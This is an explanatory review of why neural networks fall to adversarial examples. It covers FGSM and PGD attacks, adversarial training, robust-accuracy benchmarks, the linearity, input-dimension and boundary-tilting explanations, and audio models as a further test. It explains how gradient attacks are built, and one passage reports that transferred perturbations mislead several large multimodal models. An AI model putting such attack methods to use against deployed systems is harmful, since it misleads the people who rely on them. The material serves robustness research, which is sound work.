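# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and how audio and other non-image data can test the explanations

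## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, though a person's answer would stay the same. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a neural network (a model made of layers of simple numerical units whose connection strengths are learned from examples) correctly labels a picture as a cat. After someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice, the network labels it an aeroplane, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described the effect in deep networks, and researchers have since found it in models of speech, text and many other kinds of data.

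Researchers still disagree about why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Some attribute the vulnerability to the nearly linear way networks add up their inputs, and others to the position of the boundaries between classes or the large number of input dimensions. Another explanation is that networks rely on patterns in the training data that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, but still describe the mechanism behind adversarial examples as poorly understood.

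### Measuring and making a perturbation

Write x for the input, which is a list of numbers (one per pixel and colour), y for its correct label and f for the model. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of the same length, that meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use a definition of this form in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed, and it stands in for the requirement that the true label stay the same. People can't check every candidate picture, so researchers choose a budget small enough that a person should still give the picture the same label, and they assume that this holds.

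The bars stand for a norm, which measures size. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute value among its entries, and the L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the perturbation (0.03, −0.03, 0.01), the L∞ norm is 0.03 and the L2 norm is about 0.044. The gap between the two can grow as the list gets longer. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of pixel brightness. A perturbation that changes every entry by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit of 0.5.

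To find a perturbation, most attacks follow the gradient, the slope of the model's loss. The loss L is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Training lowers it by adjusting the connection strengths; a gradient attack leaves the strengths alone and adjusts the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

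x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

If brightening a pixel would raise the loss, the attack brightens it by ε, and otherwise darkens it by ε. This is the best single step if the loss is linear in the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and reducing any pixel change larger than ε to ε. For example, with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, five steps in the same direction would change a pixel by 10/255, so PGD limits the change to 8/255.

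An untargeted attack on a cat picture succeeds if the model gives any label other than "cat". A targeted attack must make the model give one chosen label, say "ostrich", which is harder. A perturbation transfers if it also causes an error in a model other than the one it was made on. For example, an attacker can compute a perturbation on their own network and use the altered picture to attack someone else's.

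Adversarial training is the main defence. It swaps the training pictures for perturbed versions that are as hard as possible within the budget, and keeps the correct labels. With θ for the connection strengths, the training problem is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where PGD approximates the inner maximum and ordinary training handles the outer minimum.

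Robust accuracy, the usual score for a defence, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. If a model classifies 94 of 100 pictures correctly and the attacks make it misclassify 20 of those, its robust accuracy is 74%. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this is an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. AutoAttack, the standard test, combines four attacks but can still overestimate robustness. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, a defence named MeanSparse has a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a gradient attack adapted to its design.

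### The discovery and the pocket hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every picture they tried, both with small networks for handwritten digits and with large ones for photographs. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich". This was surprising because the networks classified new pictures well, so it had seemed natural that they would also classify near-copies of familiar pictures correctly.

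They first guessed that the errors sit in "pockets" of input space that are so small that a test picture almost never lands in one, but so numerous that nearly every picture is close to one. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. There is a fraction as close as you like to any point on the number line, but a randomly chosen point is almost certainly not a fraction.

The idea of pockets explains how a network can score well on tests and still be easy to attack, but not why training would produce pockets. It also fits badly with the same paper's finding that many of the perturbations fooled networks with a different architecture or networks trained on different images. If pockets were accidents of one training run, two networks should not have them in the same places. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* goes further and calls the pockets a myth, since most arbitrary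 points in input space are misclassified.

The failure of random search to find adversarial examples is weak evidence that they lie in small pockets, although it had made that idea plausible. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an image close to a flat boundary, where the wrong class fills half of the space rather than a small pocket. They prove that the chance of random noise moving the image across the boundary still shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

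### The facts that need explaining

Trained neural networks are normally vulnerable to adversarial examples. The ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0% under attack. Better accuracy on ordinary images does not make a network robust, so an explanation cannot rely on poor training or a flaw in one architecture.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely changes a network's answer. Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, trained a network on each, and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled it on each test picture. They found one for about 90% of the pictures, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those. With noise up to twice the length of the adversarial perturbation, at least one of the 2,000 changed the answer for 0.17% of these pictures. The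 share rose to 2.57% at five times the length and about 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, which has much larger photographs and 1,000 classes, noise up to ten times the length changed the answer for only 2.5% of the vulnerable pictures with one standard network and 1.4% with another. So a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size, and the gap seems wider for larger pictures, though these experiments also differ in their networks and numbers of classes.

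If a perturbation that makes an ordinary network mistake a cat for an aeroplane is magnified until it is visible, a person sees something like coloured static, with no wings. This changes when networks are made robust through adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which pictures made to fool robust networks fooled people more often than pictures made to fool ordinary ones. An explanation should cover both why static fools ordinary networks and why fooling robust ones requires something closer to a real change of content.

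Adversarial examples still transfer to models much larger than the small networks of 2013. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that perturbations computed with plain PGD on public image models also mislead GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, whose weights they could not inspect. The cause of these errors must therefore be something that separately trained models share.

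Finally, adversarial training works only partly and takes much more compute than ordinary training. When Sutton and colleagues instead trained networks on pictures with heavy random noise, accuracy fell a lot and the networks remained about as easy to attack. The usual recipe runs a ten-step attack on the training pictures, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Recipes that use less compute are prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which the network still resists the weak attack used in training but fails against stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong low-compute recipe avoided this collapse only half the time. With a safeguard added, all four runs avoided it, and a small network reached 50.45% robust accuracy on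 CIFAR-10. The only method that did better in that comparison took several times more compute.

### Robust accuracy on images in 2026

Robust accuracy has risen a great deal since 2018, when the network from the paper that made PGD training standard reached 44.04% on CIFAR-10. The table lists the best models. The CIFAR rows with an L∞ budget use RobustBench figures, which reflect the strongest known attack on each model. The other two rows use figures from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, which are based on AutoAttack alone. These two figures may be a little high, because both are for MeanSparse models, whose CIFAR scores under the L∞ budget fell by two points or more once someone adapted the attack.

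| Benchmark | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture and found an average accuracy loss of 7.6 percentage points under the L∞ budget. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

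Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 76.63%, without any adversarial training. Their network uses units that behave like coupled oscillators and self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from unlabelled data by predicting one part or view of the input from another. Because the network starts its oscillators at random, it needs a different test, and they do not treat the leaderboard scores as directly comparable. Some caution is warranted because an earlier defence built on stable dynamics scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when testers added perturbations transferred from the model it was based on.

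Bartoldson and colleagues achieved the top robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training on 300 million synthetic pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From the trend across many smaller runs, they estimate that robust accuracy levels off near 90% and that reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ operations. They also ran a small study and estimated that people classify about 90% of attacked pictures correctly. The attack had changed the rest so much that their labels no longer fit. For example, people would no longer call a picture labelled "horse" a horse. The budget of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the true label, so the fair target on this benchmark is closer to 90% than to 100%, and the best network is still about 16 points below 90%.

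### How an audio model works

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a computer records that voltage at regular intervals. The list of these samples is the waveform. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples a second, so a one-second spoken command is a list of 16,000 numbers, about five times as many as in a CIFAR-10 picture. A ten-second sentence contains slightly more numbers than a typical ImageNet input.

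Most models take their input from a front end that converts this list into a grid of time against frequency, which looks rather like a picture. The front end cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It then adds up the energies in a few dozen bands, narrow for low frequencies and wide for high ones, roughly as the ear does, and takes logarithms. Many systems compress each frame further, into a dozen or so numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Some newer models learn their own front end from raw waveforms.

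From these features, a classifier produces a single label for the whole clip, such as a command word, a speaker or a dog's bark, while a speech recogniser (ASR) produces a transcript. One common recogniser design scores every letter, plus a blank, at each time step, then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so that "hh-e-ll-lo" becomes "hello". Other designs generate the transcript one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. A targeted attack on a recogniser therefore has to produce a whole chosen sentence, whereas one on an image classifier has to produce only a single chosen label.

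The attacker's perturbation is a sound added to the waveform sample by sample. Because the usual front end is differentiable, the attacker can compute the gradient through the network and the front end with respect to each sample, and FGSM and PGD work as before. Researchers often state the size of the perturbation δ as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the recording x relative to the perturbation in decibels: 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂). The perturbation has a tenth of the recording's amplitude at 20 decibels and a hundredth at 40, so a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation.

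A second modality helps because image research has not separated several possible causes. Nearly all of its results come from a few standard input sizes, L∞ or L2 budgets and a small family of architectures, and rely on human sight to judge what has changed. When all of these stay fixed, an explanation based on input size and one based on architecture can predict the same results. These factors are easier to separate with sound. An experimenter can record the same word at twice the sampling rate, which doubles the number of inputs without changing the word, or replace the front end and keep the network behind it. Hearing also differs from sight, since loud sounds hide quiet ones at nearby frequencies and a perturbation can be large by any norm and still inaudible. Some findings about images also do not carry over to audio. For example, targeted perturbations have often failed to transfer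 between speech recognisers, which an explanation of transfer based only on images would not have predicted.

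## Linearity and the sum of many tiny changes

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. In a linear function, the effects of separate changes to the input add up, so thousands of tiny changes can together have the same effect as one large change. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had suspected the opposite cause, the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

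### The argument

A linear classifier gives every input number a weight, adds up the weighted inputs, and picks a class according to whether the total, its score, is above a threshold. With w for the list of weights and n for the number of inputs, the score is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the premise that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of its input. An ordinary digital photograph discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, which is why they use the L∞ norm.

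The next step is arithmetic. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no entry may exceed ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ = ε · sign(w). No term then cancels another, and the score rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The L∞ norm of this perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel. The shift is then zero on average, and its typical size is only εm√n if all the weights have size m.

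For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072 and the usual ε is 8/255. The chosen perturbation shifts the score by about 96m, while a random one typically shifts it by about 1.7m. The chosen perturbation therefore has 55 times the effect, even though both change every pixel by the same amount and are equally large by either norm. This would explain why networks withstand random noise so much better than an attack.

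The remaining premise is that deep networks behave enough like linear classifiers for the same sum to matter. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers build them that way to make them easy to train. The common rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. Older units with an S-shaped response also train best in the middle of their range, where the curve is nearly straight.

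The one-step attack, FGSM, follows directly. Near a given picture, with g for the gradient of the loss,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

This is the same sum as before with g in place of w, so the best perturbation is ε · sign(g). It raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. If the budget limits the L2 norm instead, the best perturbation points along g and raises the loss by ε times the Euclidean length of g. The approximation is more accurate the closer the loss is to linear between x and x + δ.

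### What the first experiments found

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, FGSM raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A network that classified all ten digits using maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget was large, since each pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read digits altered that much. FGSM uses only the slope of the loss at one point, which would be a poor guide if the loss curved sharply within the budget, so the attack's success is evidence for the linearity hypothesis.

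Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a picture of a 4 progressively further along the attack direction and tracked the maxout network's ten class scores. The scores changed linearly over long stretches, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, though the plot covers only one picture.

For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit responds only to inputs near a learned centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, against 60.6% on ordinary digits. Such networks generalise poorly, and every deeper version with enough nonlinearity to resist the attack did badly even on its training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

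The hypothesis also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. To harm a second model, a perturbation only needs to be large enough and to point partly in the direction that increases that model's loss. Many different directions satisfy the second condition. To explain why different models often give the same wrong label, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. They made adversarial examples on the maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. The linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong, and the RBF network did so in 54.3%. The linear classifier's higher agreement fits the proposal. But the RBF network was chosen for its nonlinearity, and its agreement is still far above chance.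 Some of the agreement may also only reflect that certain digits look alike. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis does not explain all the errors that transfer.

### Linear problems without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept the arithmetic but object that it is incomplete, because whether a shift of 96m changes the answer also depends on how far the score was from the threshold. If weights and pixels keep their typical sizes as n grows, the image's own contribution to the score, w·x, also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to it.

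Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and adding a little noise to both versions. For each version, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as it can from the training examples of both classes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool them on 99% of the test digits, the researchers needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both norms correspond to a typical change of roughly 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images have 51 times as many pixels.

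They also constructed a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and gives nearly equal weights to the 5,000 pixels on the right. If each of those weights is 1, a black half adds 0 to the score, a white half adds 5,000, and the threshold is 2,500. Changing every pixel by 8/255 shifts the score by only 157. To reach the threshold, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, at which point a person couldn't tell the class either.

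Their third point is that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool a deep network on photographs are invisible in the image and look like fine-grained noise when viewed alone. The vulnerability of linear classifiers may therefore be a different and milder problem.

These objections show that linear behaviour in many dimensions is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. A linear classifier is vulnerable only if ε times the sum of its absolute weights exceeds the usual distance between its score and the threshold. When ε is small, this requires a lot of the weight to lie on directions in which natural pictures of the two classes hardly differ. Tanay and Griffin attribute this weighting to a boundary that tilts towards such directions during training.

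### Robust networks are often straighter

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that robust networks were more linear than ordinary ones, the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity caused the vulnerability. Adversarial training greatly reduced the loss's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes, around each picture. When they penalised curvature directly instead of training on adversarial examples, the networks became about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

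Sotoudeh and Thakur measured linearity more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A ReLU network divides input space into a huge number of small regions and is exactly linear within each. Their method finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region into another. The same change in input crossed up to five times fewer regions in robustly trained networks than in ordinary ones.

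Sotoudeh and Thakur then examined the line from a picture to its FGSM counterpart in ordinary networks. The line crossed many regions, usually more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the picture by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

That conclusion is too strong. They concede that the attack doesn't need the whole line to lie in one region or the gradient to be constant. The rise in the loss equals the average, along the line, of the gradient's dot product with δ. The gradient can therefore change a great deal and δ will still raise the loss, as long as this average is positive. Their measurements do show that the slope at the original picture poorly predicts how much the loss will rise.

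The results on robust networks are easier to understand if we distinguish linearity from steepness. Suppose two networks have perfectly linear losses, but the absolute values of the gradient entries sum to 10 for the first and 100 for the second. An attack that can change each input by up to 8/255 can raise the first loss by about 0.3 and the second by about 3.1. The second network is much more vulnerable, even though its loss is no more linear. According to the summing argument, the danger comes from a steep slope spread over many inputs.

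A penalty on curvature can reduce steepness too. The usual loss cannot fall below zero, and training brings it close to zero on most training pictures. A function that is almost at its minimum and curves only slightly cannot be steep there. Low curvature also makes a one-step attack a better estimate of the worst case, which helps when networks train on such attacks. *SORA* (2026) describes a penalty of this kind, introduced in 2024. It takes two random points within the budget of a training picture and a third point on the line between them, then penalises the gap between the loss at the third point and the value given by a straight line between the losses at the first two. The penalty reduces catastrophic overfitting even with large budgets and long training. In 2019, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reported record robustness from training networks to be locally linear,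 in a fifth of the time adversarial training took.

So "too linear" is the wrong explanation, and the advice to seek more nonlinear models has not held up. The argument that many small effects add up still applies, but only as a narrower claim about the size of the gradient.

Two experiments that appear to support the original claim are weak evidence for it. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) trained MNIST networks with different penalties on large weights and attacked them with FGSM. Networks with weaker penalties made more confident errors, but the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so no setting was clearly more robust. The penalty shrinks weights but doesn't make a network less linear. Multiplying a network's final scores by a constant also changes its confidence without changing its decisions. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) used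 linear classifiers to alter training pictures so that deep networks would learn little from them. Networks trained partly on these pictures lost more accuracy under FGSM. However, the paper uses this loss of accuracy to measure linearity, so it cannot also test whether linearity causes vulnerability.

### Vulnerability and the number of inputs

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the original estimate of how fast vulnerability grows. The shift εmn is proportional to n only if the average weight m stays fixed as n grows. In practice, networks start training with random weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps a unit's output at about the same scale regardless of how many inputs it has. Putting m = 1/√n into the formula gives a shift of ε√n.

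For a CIFAR-10 picture, m is then about 0.018, and the shift of 96m is about 1.7. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the score of an unaltered picture is also around 1, so the perturbation can easily reverse its sign. With four times as many pixels, the shift doubles to 3.5 while the unaltered score stays near 1. Tanay and Griffin's objection doesn't apply here, because a picture's own terms mostly cancel when the weights are random. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n growth holds at the start of training for ReLU networks with ordinary or convolutional layers, almost regardless of their architecture.

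To see what happens after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Copying adds no information, and accuracy on pictures without adversarial changes stayed the same. The summed absolute gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence on size, but accuracy had begun to fall by the time the dependence nearly vanished. A similar experiment that shrank large photographs showed much the same dependence.

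Tanay and Griffin had also enlarged pictures and found no effect, probably because their classifier was a linear SVM. When one pixel becomes several copies, a linear SVM can divide the old weight among them, which leaves the sum of absolute weights unchanged. A deep network starts from random weights whose absolute values sum to about √n, so the sum grows with the picture, and ordinary training evidently doesn't undo all of that growth. Enlarging a picture doesn't change its content, so the network becomes easier to attack because of how it is initialized and trained.

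In a much larger test published in June 2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues trained 192 networks on three sets of pictures (seeds, food and AI-generated images), each shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They covered four architectures, with and without defences, and recorded the mean squared change per pixel that PGD needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 on food and more than 20 on AI-generated images as the side grew from 64 to 400 pixels.

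The √n rule predicts a factor of 39, because the number of inputs rises 39-fold and the change is squared. Among the undefended networks, the actual factor on those two sets ranged from about 6.5 to about 130. Larger pictures were consistently easier to attack, but by very different amounts. The number of inputs was not the only difference, because shrinking a photograph also removes fine detail that a network might rely on. One of the four architectures resized every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it, so its own number of inputs never changed, yet it also became more vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the data and the geometry of high-dimensional space or in the networks.

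### Why the attack is easy and where the weight comes from

The linear account is strongest at explaining why a simple search succeeds. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that a single step is enough for networks with random weights. They take inputs with n dimensions and length √n, at which the output is typically around 1 and the length of the gradient doesn't depend on n. The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √n, so a step of constant length reverses the sign of the output. The length of that step relative to the input shrinks as 1/√n. With 3,072 dimensions, it is about 2% of the input's length, times a constant. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the proof to networks with more layers. It also notes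 that purely geometric arguments can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why they are so easy to find.

These proofs apply to any list of numbers, including a waveform, but the experiments on trained networks all used images. One-step attacks that work on images may not work on sound, because speech models have a front end.

For trained networks, the account works best when the budget is small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was, however they trained it. But in that comparison they used a budget of 0.5% of the brightness range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and curvature matters more at larger budgets. The account also fits poorly with networks trained to resist a single-step attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout network on FGSM examples, its error under FGSM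 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but later work found that networks trained this way still fail against PGD. Bubeck and colleagues write that explaining this in theory remains a challenge.

The larger gap is that an attacker can use the gradient to find which change to make to the input, but the gradient doesn't explain why that change works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents the first-order calculation as the cleanest reason to think adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. But that calculation takes the weights as given and leaves out how training produced them. Something in training must leave a lot of weight on directions that mean nothing to a person, or at least fail to remove it.

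Measurements by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point to two possible reasons why trained networks have large gradients. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images, which suggests that away from its training data a network partly keeps the large random gradients it started with. The last few points of test accuracy also came with a considerable increase in the gradients. If the larger gradients produce the extra accuracy, they come partly from patterns that help predict the label.

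## Decision boundaries close to low-dimensional data

Training examples constrain a network only in the directions in which they vary. If natural pictures vary in only a few directions out of thousands, a network can put a lot of weight on the other directions without losing accuracy, and an attacker can then exploit that weight. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from this idea. In these explanations, the boundary between two classes passes very close to the data, and a small change can cross it in a direction in which ordinary pictures hardly differ.

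### The data manifold and the directions off it

A picture made from 3,072 random numbers almost always looks like static rather than a photograph. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural pictures lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, all the pictures of one printed letter that differ only in position, shear, size and angle form a six-dimensional surface, because six numbers determine each picture.

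Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) drew attention to codimension in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. A k-dimensional manifold in an n-dimensional input space has codimension n − k. If the letter pictures have 28 × 28 pixels, the codimension is 784 − 6 = 778. At each point on the surface, k directions run along it and n − k directions are at right angles to it. An on-manifold perturbation produces another natural picture, such as the same letter turned slightly. An off-manifold perturbation leaves the surface, so it doesn't bring the picture closer to real examples of the other class.

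For photographs, the codimension seems to be very high. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural pictures in each CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions. Their method compares the distances from each picture to its two nearest neighbours, and it underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. A cruder method is to find a flat subspace that contains most of the variation. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 216 dimensions hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. Either figure leaves more than 2,800 directions in which the pictures vary little.

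### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin showed how a boundary can separate two classes well and still lie very close to both. Suppose every input has two coordinates, s and t. In class A, s is always −1, and in class B it is always 1. The other coordinate, t, varies between −0.01 and 0.01 independently of the class. The obvious boundary is the vertical line s = 0, which is 1 unit from every example.

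If we tilt the boundary to the line s + 20t = 0, which is almost horizontal, the classifier still makes no errors, because s + 20t is between 0.8 and 1.2 for class B and between −1.2 and −0.8 for class A. But the point (1, 0) is now only 0.05 from the boundary, and the shortest way across is almost straight down, along t, the coordinate that carries no information about the class.

Random noise slightly longer than 0.05 would often cross this boundary too in two dimensions, but rarely in thousands of dimensions. Tilting therefore fits the finding that networks withstand random noise much better than an attack.

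A tilted boundary can lie close to the data even when the data vary slightly in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case in which the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Turning the boundary from 9° to 81° away from upright changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input.

Tanay and Griffin attributed the boundary's tilt to overfitting. To test this, they trained linear SVMs on the handwritten 3s and 7s with seven strengths of penalty on large weights. They then measured the angle between each SVM's weights and those of a classifier that picks the class with the closer average picture. The angle was about 4° with the strongest penalty and 83° with the weakest. As the penalty weakened, the training error approached zero, the test error began to rise, and the weights moved onto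 directions in which the digits vary little. The perturbations that fooled the classifier also became smaller and looked more like fine static, as they do for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin suggested that a nonlinear version of the same overfitting makes deep networks vulnerable.

But deep networks are vulnerable even when their test accuracy is excellent, whereas the strongly tilted SVMs had begun to lose accuracy. The SVMs also never tilted along completely flat directions, because these cannot help a classifier fit its training examples. If deep networks have weight along these directions, something else must explain it.

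### How unused directions keep their random weights

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi found such an explanation for a network with one hidden layer of m units:

N(x) = u₁ · max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ · max(0, wₘ·x)

The sign of N(x) gives the class. Each wᵢ is a list of n weights, which start as random numbers with variance 1/n. Each uᵢ is fixed at either 1/√m or −1/√m, so only the wᵢ change during training.

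For a training example x with label y = 1 or −1, let L be the loss as a function of yN(x), and L′ its slope. If unit i is active, meaning that wᵢ·x is positive, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

L′(yN(x)) · y · uᵢ · x

and if the unit is inactive, the gradient is zero. Everything in this product except x is a single number, so each training step changes wᵢ only by adding or subtracting multiples of training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace P, every change to wᵢ lies in P as well. Call the part of wᵢ at right angles to P rᵢ. Training never changes rᵢ, so it keeps its random starting value.

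These unchanged parts have no effect on any input in P, because rᵢ·x = 0 there. They do affect what happens when an attacker leaves P. Write ℓ for the codimension. Each rᵢ has ℓ random components with variance 1/n, so its squared length is about ℓ/n. The slope of N at right angles to P is the sum of uᵢrᵢ over the active units. Because the rᵢ are independent, their squared lengths add up, and if q units are active the slope is about

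√(qℓ / (mn))

Melamed and colleagues prove that the slope is at least this value divided by √2, except with a probability of at most e^(−ℓ/16).

Suppose that CIFAR-10 pictures lie exactly in the 216-dimensional subspace, so that ℓ is 2,856, and that half the units are active. The slope is then about 0.68. Outputs stay moderate because the loss flattens exponentially as they grow, which effectively stops training. If the output is 5 and the slope stays constant, a step of about 7 at right angles to the data reverses the output's sign. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, that step is 13% of the picture's length. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 inputs, the slope and the step are about the same, but the step is only 2% of the picture's length.

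The slope may not stay constant, because units switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore also prove that a perturbation can reverse the network's classification of any input in P. Its direction is the sum of rᵢ over all units with negative uᵢ, minus the sum over all units with positive uᵢ. This direction or its opposite works for every input in P, and only the distance depends on the input. However, the proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²n). With 3,072 input dimensions, that limits the network to fewer than ten hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof technique.

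Two remedies follow from the derivation. The first is to start with smaller weights, which makes the rᵢ smaller. If the initial variance is about 1/n² instead of 1/n, the slope off the subspace is at most 1/√n, and changing an output of ordinary size takes a perturbation about as long as the input. The second is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With a factor of 0.9999 and n = 3,072, shrinking the rᵢ enough for the same guarantee takes about 44,000 steps.

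Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, using a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST reduced to 32 dimensions. They ran PGD on 200 points with perturbations confined to the data subspace, confined to directions at right angles to it, or unrestricted. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the perturbation needed in the last two cases but made almost no difference within the subspace. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because they changed only the supposed cause and vulnerability fell where the theory predicts. However, they had made both datasets lie exactly in a linear subspace.

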